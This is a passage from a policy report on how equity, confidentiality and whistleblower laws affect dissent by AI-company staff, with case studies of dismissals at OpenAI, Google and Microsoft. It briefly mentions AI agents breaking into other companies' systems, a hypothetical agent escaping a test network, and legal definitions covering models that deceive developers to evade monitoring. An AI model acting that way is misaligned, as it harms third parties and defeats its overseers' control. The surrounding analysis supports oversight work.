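### How vesting and share sales affect dissent

Even without any agreement to stay silent, the timing of equity can influence when people object or leave. Many companies set a "cliff", an initial period before any equity vests. Suppose a new researcher receives $2.4 million of equity that vests evenly over four years, or $50,000 a month, with a six-month cliff. The researcher would get nothing by leaving after four months, but $300,000 by leaving after six. A researcher with doubts in the fourth month therefore has a strong reason to wait two months.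 Jacob Coxon faced roughly this choice at Anthropic. He left without waiting, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation.

Without the cliff, the same researcher would keep $200,000 on leaving in the fourth month. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI had ended its vesting restriction for new hires as it competed for talent. The company may have wanted mainly to attract recruits, but the change also means that a new employee loses less money by resigning, or by objecting and being dismissed. The researcher would still have a reason to stay, because $2.2 million would not yet have vested.

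Vested shares are useful to departing employees only if they can sell them. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months with about $700,000 in shares. He could not legally sell them until the company went public and then completed a lockup, a further period in which insiders may not sell. He advised former colleagues to sell through tender offers if they were eligible.

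Ho, who had left to start a business, argued publicly that AI companies were overvalued even though a lower valuation would hurt him, so owning shares does not always keep people quiet. A former OpenAI employee who joined METR sold all their equity to avoid a conflict of interest, but said that opportunities to sell were infrequent and that OpenAI had not allowed them to donate the shares.

A tender offer can therefore make it financially easier for employees to dissent. An employee who turns $1 million of shares into cash can live without a salary for years and no longer needs the company's permission to sell those shares. A stock market listing would free many people at once, because after the lockup former employees could normally sell through a broker. Until then, a private company that can choose who takes part in a sale has power over its critics, even if it never excludes any of them.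 OpenAI said in 2024 that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, which is weaker than a promise never to exclude a critic.

### Protecting secrets without blocking warnings

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Training methods may have been expensive to develop, and competitors would want to copy them. Employees may also see users' private conversations, or security flaws that criminals could exploit before anyone fixes them.

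A confidentiality agreement can protect sensitive information and still allow safety warnings. It can list what nobody may publish, such as model weights, source code, personal data and working attacks, and state that employees may always take safety concerns to regulators. It can also let employees tell the public in general terms that the company missed a safety commitment. For example, a researcher could say that a model went on sale before the company had finished its promised biological weapons tests, without publishing the test questions or the model's answers. The agreement has to state this exception explicitly, because the fact that the tests were unfinished is itself confidential.

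The former employee at METR supported another proposal, in which a company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a particular level of capability. Employees could anonymously attach corrections, which the company would have to display beside the statement. This would let staff challenge a claim without going to a journalist, though someone would have to check that the corrections came from employees and revealed nothing dangerous.

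Better contracts would not remove every reason for silence. The same person said that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They thought confidentiality agreements and informal pressure were stronger barriers to safety criticism than non-disparagement clauses. For example, a company might become less willing to collaborate or make life harder for a critic's former colleagues. This is one person's experience, and they had already sold their shares, so they had less to fear than Kokotajlo did.

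Warnings are hardest to handle when the public cannot judge them without seeing the dangerous details. A researcher who finds that a model can help design a pathogen cannot responsibly publish the proof, and a general statement may convince nobody. The researcher needs a regulator or independent body with the expertise to examine the evidence in private.

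## Legal protection for whistleblowers

A researcher who privately shows an official evidence of danger may still lose their job for it. Their legal protection depends on where they work, what their job is and what they report. California has protections specifically for staff at AI developers, while New York and Illinois protect them mainly through general whistleblower laws. Congress has considered several AI bills but has not passed an AI whistleblower law.

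### Who can report what in California

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and its whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Others may have qualified without disclosing how much computing power they used.

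The act gives its broadest protection to covered employees, the staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists four such incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, which leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
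- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI points out that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then, employees outside the safety team can't be sure the law would protect them if they spoke up.

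A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, as long as it results from a catastrophic risk. Besides exceeding 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

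- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion, because Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* excludes lost equity value from property damage. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe what they report.

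Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* lists who may receive these reports: the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. SB 53 does not explicitly protect someone who tells the public, even when the danger is imminent.

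Developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. They must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example through an annual written notice that each of them acknowledges.

Everyone else at a California developer relies on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of suspected violations, including breaches of SB 53. Smith (2026) explains in *California Labor Code section 1102.5* that the statute also protects employees who refuse to do something illegal. Contractors generally have neither protection, although LawAI notes that companies often hire them to test models for dangerous weaknesses.

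### The anonymous channel and the courts

A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules. It must update the person each month on its investigation and response. OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for such updates on safety concerns, so the law gives some of its staff a protection the policy lacks. Large frontier developers must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but may withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it.

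LawAI found a gap between these rules and the ban on retaliation. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but the ban protects only those with reasonable cause for their belief. If an engineer sincerely reports a danger on weak evidence, and the company then identifies and demotes them, they may have no claim under SB 53. Identifying the sender could be fairly easy if only a small safety team can use the channel, and the act does not explicitly forbid a company from trying.

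If an employee sues, the case has two steps:

1. The employee shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. It need not be the only reason.
2. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose a company dismisses a covered engineer three weeks after the engineer made a report to the attorney general, and cites missed deadlines. The timing may help the engineer with the first step. To win at the second step, the company might produce poor reviews from before the report, or show that it dismissed other engineers with similar records. Winning at that step is much harder for a company that documents performance problems only after an employee complains.

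A court can also order temporary relief before trial, such as reinstatement, if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. For an employee whose equity vests at $50,000 a month, reinstatement could prevent the loss of $1.2 million in shares over a two-year lawsuit. The company may still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to the claim.

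An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can recover legal fees as well as damages. California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. The prospect of a lawsuit and bad publicity probably deters a large developer more than the penalty does.

There are no official figures yet on how employees have used the law. Starting in 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised annual totals for the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. These totals will leave out reports that went only to a manager or an internal channel. Individual reports will be harder to see because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Courts have had less than a year to interpret the new provisions.

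### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

LawAI mainly criticizes SB 53 for its catastrophic threshold. An employee who expects an accident to kill 49 people would not meet it, whereas New York's law can cover serious harm to one person. Few employees could predict a death toll that exactly, which is part of the problem, because an engineer must judge whether a new kind of accident could reach 50 casualties. Even hundreds of deaths might not qualify if one model caused them in separate incidents. The definition also excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs a model to carry out.

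It is also unclear what happens after a report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a developer is not breaking the law, and LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks. The law could therefore fully protect an employee who reports a danger that no official has the power to stop.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow law. The staff responsible for these risks probably understand them best, so their reports should be better informed. Officials have limited expertise, and a large number of poorly founded warnings could make them miss the serious ones. Once an employee has made a protected report, the company needs unusually strong evidence to defend dismissing them, so a broader law would affect more ordinary personnel decisions. Limiting who can receive reports also keeps model weights and weapons information away from the public.

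These arguments better support limits on who may receive a disclosure than limits on which employees may make one. The attorney general can keep a secret equally well whether it comes from a safety researcher or a product engineer. A product engineer's warning may be less reliable on average, but the requirement of reasonable cause already excludes baseless warnings.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

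Since 26 January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected current and former employees, as well as individual contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report to a supervisor or a public body, including a member of Congress. They must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent or another exception applies. Staff will also be able to report breaches of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers, once it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

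Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect reports of illegality, with New York as the exception. Illinois has also extended protection beyond illegality. Since 1 January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315, a transparency bill for the largest AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes whistleblower protections as common to the California, New York and Illinois approaches, with independent audits as the main addition in Illinois.

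California's Labor Code covers people whose employment contracts fall under California law. An engineer in a company's New York office may therefore have broader rights than a colleague with the same job in San Francisco.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation through their own work. SB 53 has no such protection for relatives, which LawAI considers a serious omission in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The European Commission's AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025, before the directive covered AI Act breaches.

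The EU's whistleblower directive protects many kinds of people, but only when they report breaches of EU law, so it may not cover reports of a dangerous decision that breaks no rule. It does not apply to DeepMind's staff in London, because Britain has left the EU. British law, which has protected whistleblowers since 1999, covers workers who reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest when they report a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety.

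### Federal law and the test for danger

Most federal whistleblower laws for private companies protect reports about particular subjects, such as fraud against shareholders. Developers that sell to the government may be a partial exception. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point to a provision of the 2013 defence bill that protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing. That law and a similar one for defence contractors also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, including reports to members of Congress. OpenAI and Google have Pentagon contracts, so some of their staff may already have federal protection. It is unclear whether a court would apply either law to a danger unrelated to the contract.

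Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
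- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

Whistleblowers could go to a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress, as well as a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered the case of Teresa Chambers, whom the government had dismissed as chief of the US Park Police after she spoke publicly about a shortage of officers. The court examined how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Courts applying the phrase do not look for a minimum number of deaths.

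California's SB 53 uses nearly the same words as the federal test but adds a catastrophic threshold and a list of incident types. Suppose an employee has evidence that a medical chatbot will soon give a dozen patients a fatal dose of a drug. This danger is probably substantial and specific enough for the federal test, but it involves too few people for SB 53 and does not match any of its incident types. A general fear that AI might kill everyone in 20 years could fail the federal test because it is too remote. Staff who object to the overall pace of development would therefore need evidence about a particular system or decision.

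| Law | Whom it protects | Danger they can report when nobody has broken the law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety incidents | Catastrophic only | In force since January 2026 |
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | None | In force |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Substantial and specific | In force in this form since January 2022 |
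| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Substantial and specific | In force in this form since January 2025 |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Generally none | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Not law |

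The condition in the last row could weaken the federal bill considerably. Gitau and colleagues argue that an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could claim that almost any response, however superficial, was appropriate. The condition could also make it harder to protect the first person to report a danger, because management would not yet have had a chance to respond. The bill's protection of reasonable beliefs would help, but removing the condition would be simpler.

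An employee who won could get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide the complaint, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration first.

Double back pay may be worth much less to an AI researcher than it appears. Suppose a company illegally dismisses someone who earned $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in vesting equity each year, and a court reinstates them after two years. Double back pay would be $1.6 million if it includes only salary, but $4 million if it also includes equity. The bill does not mention equity, and Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state that taking back equity counts as retaliation.

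They also want the government to be able to punish a company for imposing a silencing agreement, even if the company never enforces it. The SEC already has this power over agreements that stop people from reporting to it, and one case in the 2024 fiscal year brought an $18 million penalty. SB 53 is better than the federal bill in this respect because it forbids the restrictive contract itself.

Gitau and colleagues identify another gap in the federal bill, which concerns outside evaluators. If a researcher at an independent testing organisation discovers that a developer has misreported its results, the bill probably would not protect the researcher from the developer, because the developer neither employs nor pays them.

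They propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation, or up to $500 million for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Executives would take a fine that size seriously, but it seems excessive when one manager unfairly demotes an employee. Some of these writers work with AIWI, so they may worry more about weak penalties than excessive ones.

### Where the federal bills stand

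The Senate sent Grassley's bill to a committee on the day he introduced it, and Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no further action as of June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 outside groups wrote to the committee's chair in support of the bill.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another. Congress had not enacted a final bill by early December, so the amendment was not law.

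An early House draft of the defence bill also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon. According to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the proposal included "protected disclosures" but gave few details. The programme could help people who see how the military uses a model after delivery.

A broader proposal would have combined whistleblower protection with limits on state law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would block certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI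 Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override state laws on frontier developers.

In a letter published in December 2025, whistleblower groups had already opposed giving up states' power over AI in exchange for Grassley's bill, although they supported the bill itself (Transparency International U.S., 2025). A single national standard would be easier for companies to follow and could help employees in states with weak laws. For a New York employee, however, the exchange would be worthwhile only if the federal protection were at least as strong as the state's.

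The sponsors then turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. None of the nine sections in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is devoted to whistleblower protection, and the announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention it. The bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. An employee could presumably use this route but would need another law for protection against retaliation.

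The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect laws that apply to employers in general, so section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should survive, though parts of SB 53 might not. Under section 1102.5, staff in California could still report breaches of the new federal rules, but staff in states with weaker laws might have no similar protection.

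Progress in the House has been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. Two more proposals came from the Senate in October:

- A bipartisan bill would require more reporting from large AI contractors to the Pentagon, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.
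- The senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A bill with no whistleblower section can still help employees indirectly. If it requires a company to report incidents, hiding one becomes illegal, and staff can report the violation under existing protections.

### Three employees

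Suppose three people work in California for the same large frontier developer. The company is about to test an AI agent's hacking skills on an isolated network. A safety engineer who assesses incident risks finds a flaw that could let the agent reach the internet. A product engineer hears about the flaw from a colleague. A researcher elsewhere in the company objects to a lawful contract to analyse intelligence for the military.

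| Employee | Protection under California law now | Whom they can tell | Under Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Yes, with reasonable cause to suspect a catastrophic danger or a violation | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague able to act | Probably, if the company is not responding appropriately |
| Product engineer | Only for a suspected violation | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager or a colleague able to investigate | The same as the safety engineer |
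| Researcher | None for a moral objection | Nobody | None for a moral objection |

The safety engineer's legal position depends on how much damage the agent could do. OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies in July 2026, but the harm fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who expected a similar break-in might not have reasonable cause to call it catastrophic. The engineer would have a stronger case with evidence that the agent could, for example, disable hospital systems.

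The engineer would be safer reporting a violation, if there is one. If the company's published framework requires a containment check that the team skipped, the engineer does not have to estimate casualties. A good report would describe the missing check before the possible harm.

If the agent escaped and stole data without injuring anyone, the company might not have to report the incident under SB 53, because loss of control counts only when it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no death or injury requirement, so it would probably make the company report the escape.

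The product engineer knows the same facts but has less protection. Telling a manager "the agent might get out" reveals no violation, so neither California law clearly forbids the company from punishing the engineer for it. The product engineer could pass the information to the safety engineer, who could then make a protected report, but SB 53 would not protect the product engineer for passing it on. In the company's New York office, the same warning to a supervisor would probably be protected as a report of a substantial and specific danger. If the company has a Pentagon contract, the law for defence contractors might protect the product engineer in either state.

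The researcher has the weakest claim, since neither California law protects a report about a lawful military contract. Moving to Europe would not help much, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Grassley's bill, unlike SB 53, does not exclude lawful government activity, but it protects reports of violations or specific dangers, and a belief that the contract is immoral does not qualify as either.

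Evidence of a concrete problem would strengthen the researcher's legal position. If tests showed that the model often confused civilians with combatants, and managers ignored the results, the researcher could argue under Grassley's bill that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. If the company had given the Pentagon false test results, that could be a reportable violation under existing law.

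## Dismissal of employees who object

A company that dismisses a critic almost never gives the criticism as its reason. It cites a leak, a disruption or some other misconduct, and sometimes the accusation is true. Even when it is, the employee's objection may also have led to the dismissal, and outsiders have to work out whether it did.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety and had recently spoken frankly about it in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes some of their posts from September. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%, and Wang warned about rushing towards AI that improves itself. About three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak wrote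 that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. The table combines the researchers' posts with the fuller explanations in their letter. The posts are taken from reports by Huo and by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.

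| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' written reasoning; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Testing models for misaligned behaviour; seeking agreement between companies to keep models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared company secrets |
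| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

Korbak said he heard this in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who gave no details and put nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

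On 8 October the three published their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They warned that the dismissals, and the rumours that followed, had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal a month earlier. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups.

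Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a story in The Information about a new, less monitorable model design. They said the story had damaged their efforts to persuade companies to limit such designs. Another rumour concerned a memo to the board, which they said nobody had raised with them before they left.

OpenAI answered the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Huo that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

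An unnamed research leader sent staff a memo on 7 October, before the researchers went public. The leader strongly agreed with the researchers' three recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." This was a sensible assurance to give worried colleagues, but it did not address the part of the researchers' complaint about which contacts with outsiders the company now allowed.

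OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Its account of METR's role is also unclear. According to The Straits Times, the company said on 1 October that the violations included work involving an outside evaluator. Forlini wrote eight days later that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. The company may have been adding to its first explanation or moving away from it.

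### What came out later

At the end of October, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones before dismissing them. The company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research.

OpenAI had good reason to dislike this. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, so it could expect investigations and lawsuits, and it needed records of what its staff had told outsiders. Disappearing messages also make it hard to check whether anyone shared a secret. But using them does not show that anyone did, and many people in security and AI use them routinely. Greenblatt also worked for an organisation that OpenAI had given access to its records, so the content of the chats matters more than the fact that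 they took place.

The two sides may disagree less about what happened than their statements suggest. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say they followed the company's "norms as they stood at the time". Both could be true if the written policy was strict but everyday practice was much looser. If managers had tolerated informal chats with METR and Redwood all summer, the three researchers could have broken the policy while doing what everyone around them did.

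The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders, but Wang's case fits this argument least well. She says the reason she was given concerned a colleague's inbox. If her account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh response to a mistake she reported herself. If OpenAI is right that each researcher committed several violations, her account leaves something out. She had also publicly questioned the Pentagon deal in March and kept her job for another seven months, which counts against the idea that OpenAI dismisses all its critics.

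Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November, but it is unclear whether the company replied. The lawmakers asked the right questions, although they had already assumed part of the answer by calling the three "apparent whistleblowers". Members of Congress from the minority party generally can't force a company to answer such questions.

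### The dismissal over "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

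Sayidali and colleagues emphasise that she was dismissed within weeks of her objections. They write that almost no one can prove it was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. They are right that proof is difficult, since an outsider cannot show that OpenAI invented its reason for dismissing her, but OpenAI cannot easily show that the reason was genuine either.

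An employee who complains of discrimination has also raised a concern. If a male colleague complained in good faith, OpenAI owed him an investigation and protection from retaliation, however inconvenient the timing. Publishing the evidence might have identified him. The company would have been wrong either to ignore his complaint because Beiermeister was a known critic or to use a weak complaint to get rid of her.

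News coverage made it harder to separate the two matters. The dismissal became public in February, the same week that a researcher resigned over advertising and an engineer posted about job losses, and KFGO presented all three as "alarm bells". Tech Brew (2026) reported the dismissal alongside the news that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team. Colleagues who read this coverage could easily infer a purge of safety staff, although the events may have had separate causes.

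### Protesters at Google and Microsoft

Employees at Google and Microsoft lost their jobs after open protests, so there is less doubt about what many of them did. On 16 April 2024, Google staff held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud business. They wanted Google to drop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week.

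Google said that the protesters had physically obstructed colleagues and kept them out of its facilities. A company can reasonably forbid this, whatever the protest is about. The harder cases involved people whose participation was disputed. No Tech for Apartheid, which organised the protest, said that some of the people Google dismissed had only been nearby or had not taken part at all. Google replied that it had confirmed each person's involvement in disruptive activity. Some of the dismissed workers took their case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on collective action.

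At Microsoft, protesters objected to the Israeli military's use of the company's Azure cloud. On 26 August 2025, seven of them, including two current employees, occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed the two employees the next day and soon dismissed two more who had joined protests at its headquarters. It cited serious breaches of its policies and code of conduct.

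A month later, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It had started a review on 15 August, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. The occupation of his office cannot have caused the review, which began earlier, although staff had been protesting for more than a year. Microsoft had found some truth in the protesters' objection, which is compatible with its view that they had broken its rules. It later added an internal route for concerns about how customers use its technology.

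| Case | What the employees objected to | Stated ground | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | A contract with the Israeli government | Disruption | The sit-ins, but not each person's part in them |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Israeli military use of Azure | Breaches of policy and the code of conduct | The office occupation |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | "Adult mode" | Sex discrimination | Very little |
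| OpenAI, October 2026 | Unsafe development, according to the three | Mishandling sensitive information | Very little |

### Why retaliation is hard to recognise

Timing is usually the first clue that a dismissal was retaliatory, because a dismissal soon after an objection is more suspicious than one two years later. But if an employee criticises the company every month, any dismissal will come shortly after a criticism. All three OpenAI researchers posted about safety throughout September, so their dismissal was bound to follow a critical post, whatever the reason for it.

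Active dissenters may also have more opportunities to break rules on information. The people who worry most about dangerous models tend to test them, read incident reports and talk to outside evaluators. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are known critics. Sixty of the critics share sensitive material with outsiders as part of their jobs, compared with 90 of the other 900. If one in ten people in such jobs breaks a rule, and the company dismisses every one of them, the figures look like this:

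| Group | Staff | In sensitive jobs | Dismissed | Share of group dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 100 | 60 | 6 | 6% |
| Others | 900 | 90 | 9 | 1% |

In a hypothetical company that treats all employees equally, critics could still be six times as likely as others to lose their jobs. A list of dismissed critics is therefore little proof of unequal treatment by itself. A fair comparison would include only people in similar jobs who committed similar breaches.

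Even that comparison can miss retaliation. If the same company searches only the messages of the 60 critics in sensitive jobs, it will find six breaches, all real and all by critics. It could then truthfully say that it dismisses everyone it catches, even though it retaliated by searching only critics. So it matters how OpenAI came to check the three researchers' phones, and whether it checked anyone else's.

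A company's motives for a dismissal can also be mixed. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, the dismissals followed an internal power struggle, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman.

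Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said that he had earlier sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of only warning him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. If his account is true, he breached confidentiality and OpenAI retaliated against him for the memo. Balesni's explanation two years later closely resembled his, which could mean that OpenAI uses leak rules against critics, or that safety researchers there repeatedly misjudge what they may share.

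The company and the dismissed employee usually both keep the best evidence private. The company may be protecting a witness, a trade secret or its position in a future lawsuit, while the employee chooses which parts of the story to tell. Both also make public statements with possible employers, investors and juries in mind, so how confident either side sounds is not a good guide to who is right.

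### Evidence that would help

| Question | Would suggest discipline | Would suggest retaliation | Publicly known about October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to non-critics who committed similar breaches? | They were dismissed too | They received a warning or nothing | Nothing |
| What started the investigation? | A routine check, or a report from someone with no stake | A search aimed at critics | Nothing definite |
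| How clear was the rule? | Written down and regularly enforced | New, vague or widely ignored | OpenAI says its policies were clear; the researchers say some were still being developed |
| Did the reasons stay the same? | Specific and consistent | Vague or changing | General, with METR's role uncertain |
| Could the employee reply first? | Yes, to each allegation | No | The researchers say nobody asked them about the rumoured board memo |
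| Who decided? | Someone unaffected by the objection | The person criticised | Unknown |

The first question is the most useful because its answer comes closest to showing what would have happened to the same person without the objection. The legal test is similar when a company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. However, a company may have few comparable cases, and no two breaches are quite alike. The answer to the fifth question is weaker evidence. Many employers dismiss people abruptly, especially those with access to secrets, so an unfair procedure may have nothing to do with dissent.

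An outside lawyer could answer most of these questions without publishing anything sensitive. The lawyer could read the investigation file and a sample of earlier cases, interview both sides, and report only whether the penalty matched those given to other staff. OpenAI's board could commission such a review. It would be a small burden compared with the distrust the dismissals have caused, but OpenAI might worry that a critical finding would help the researchers sue.

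### How colleagues interpret a dismissal

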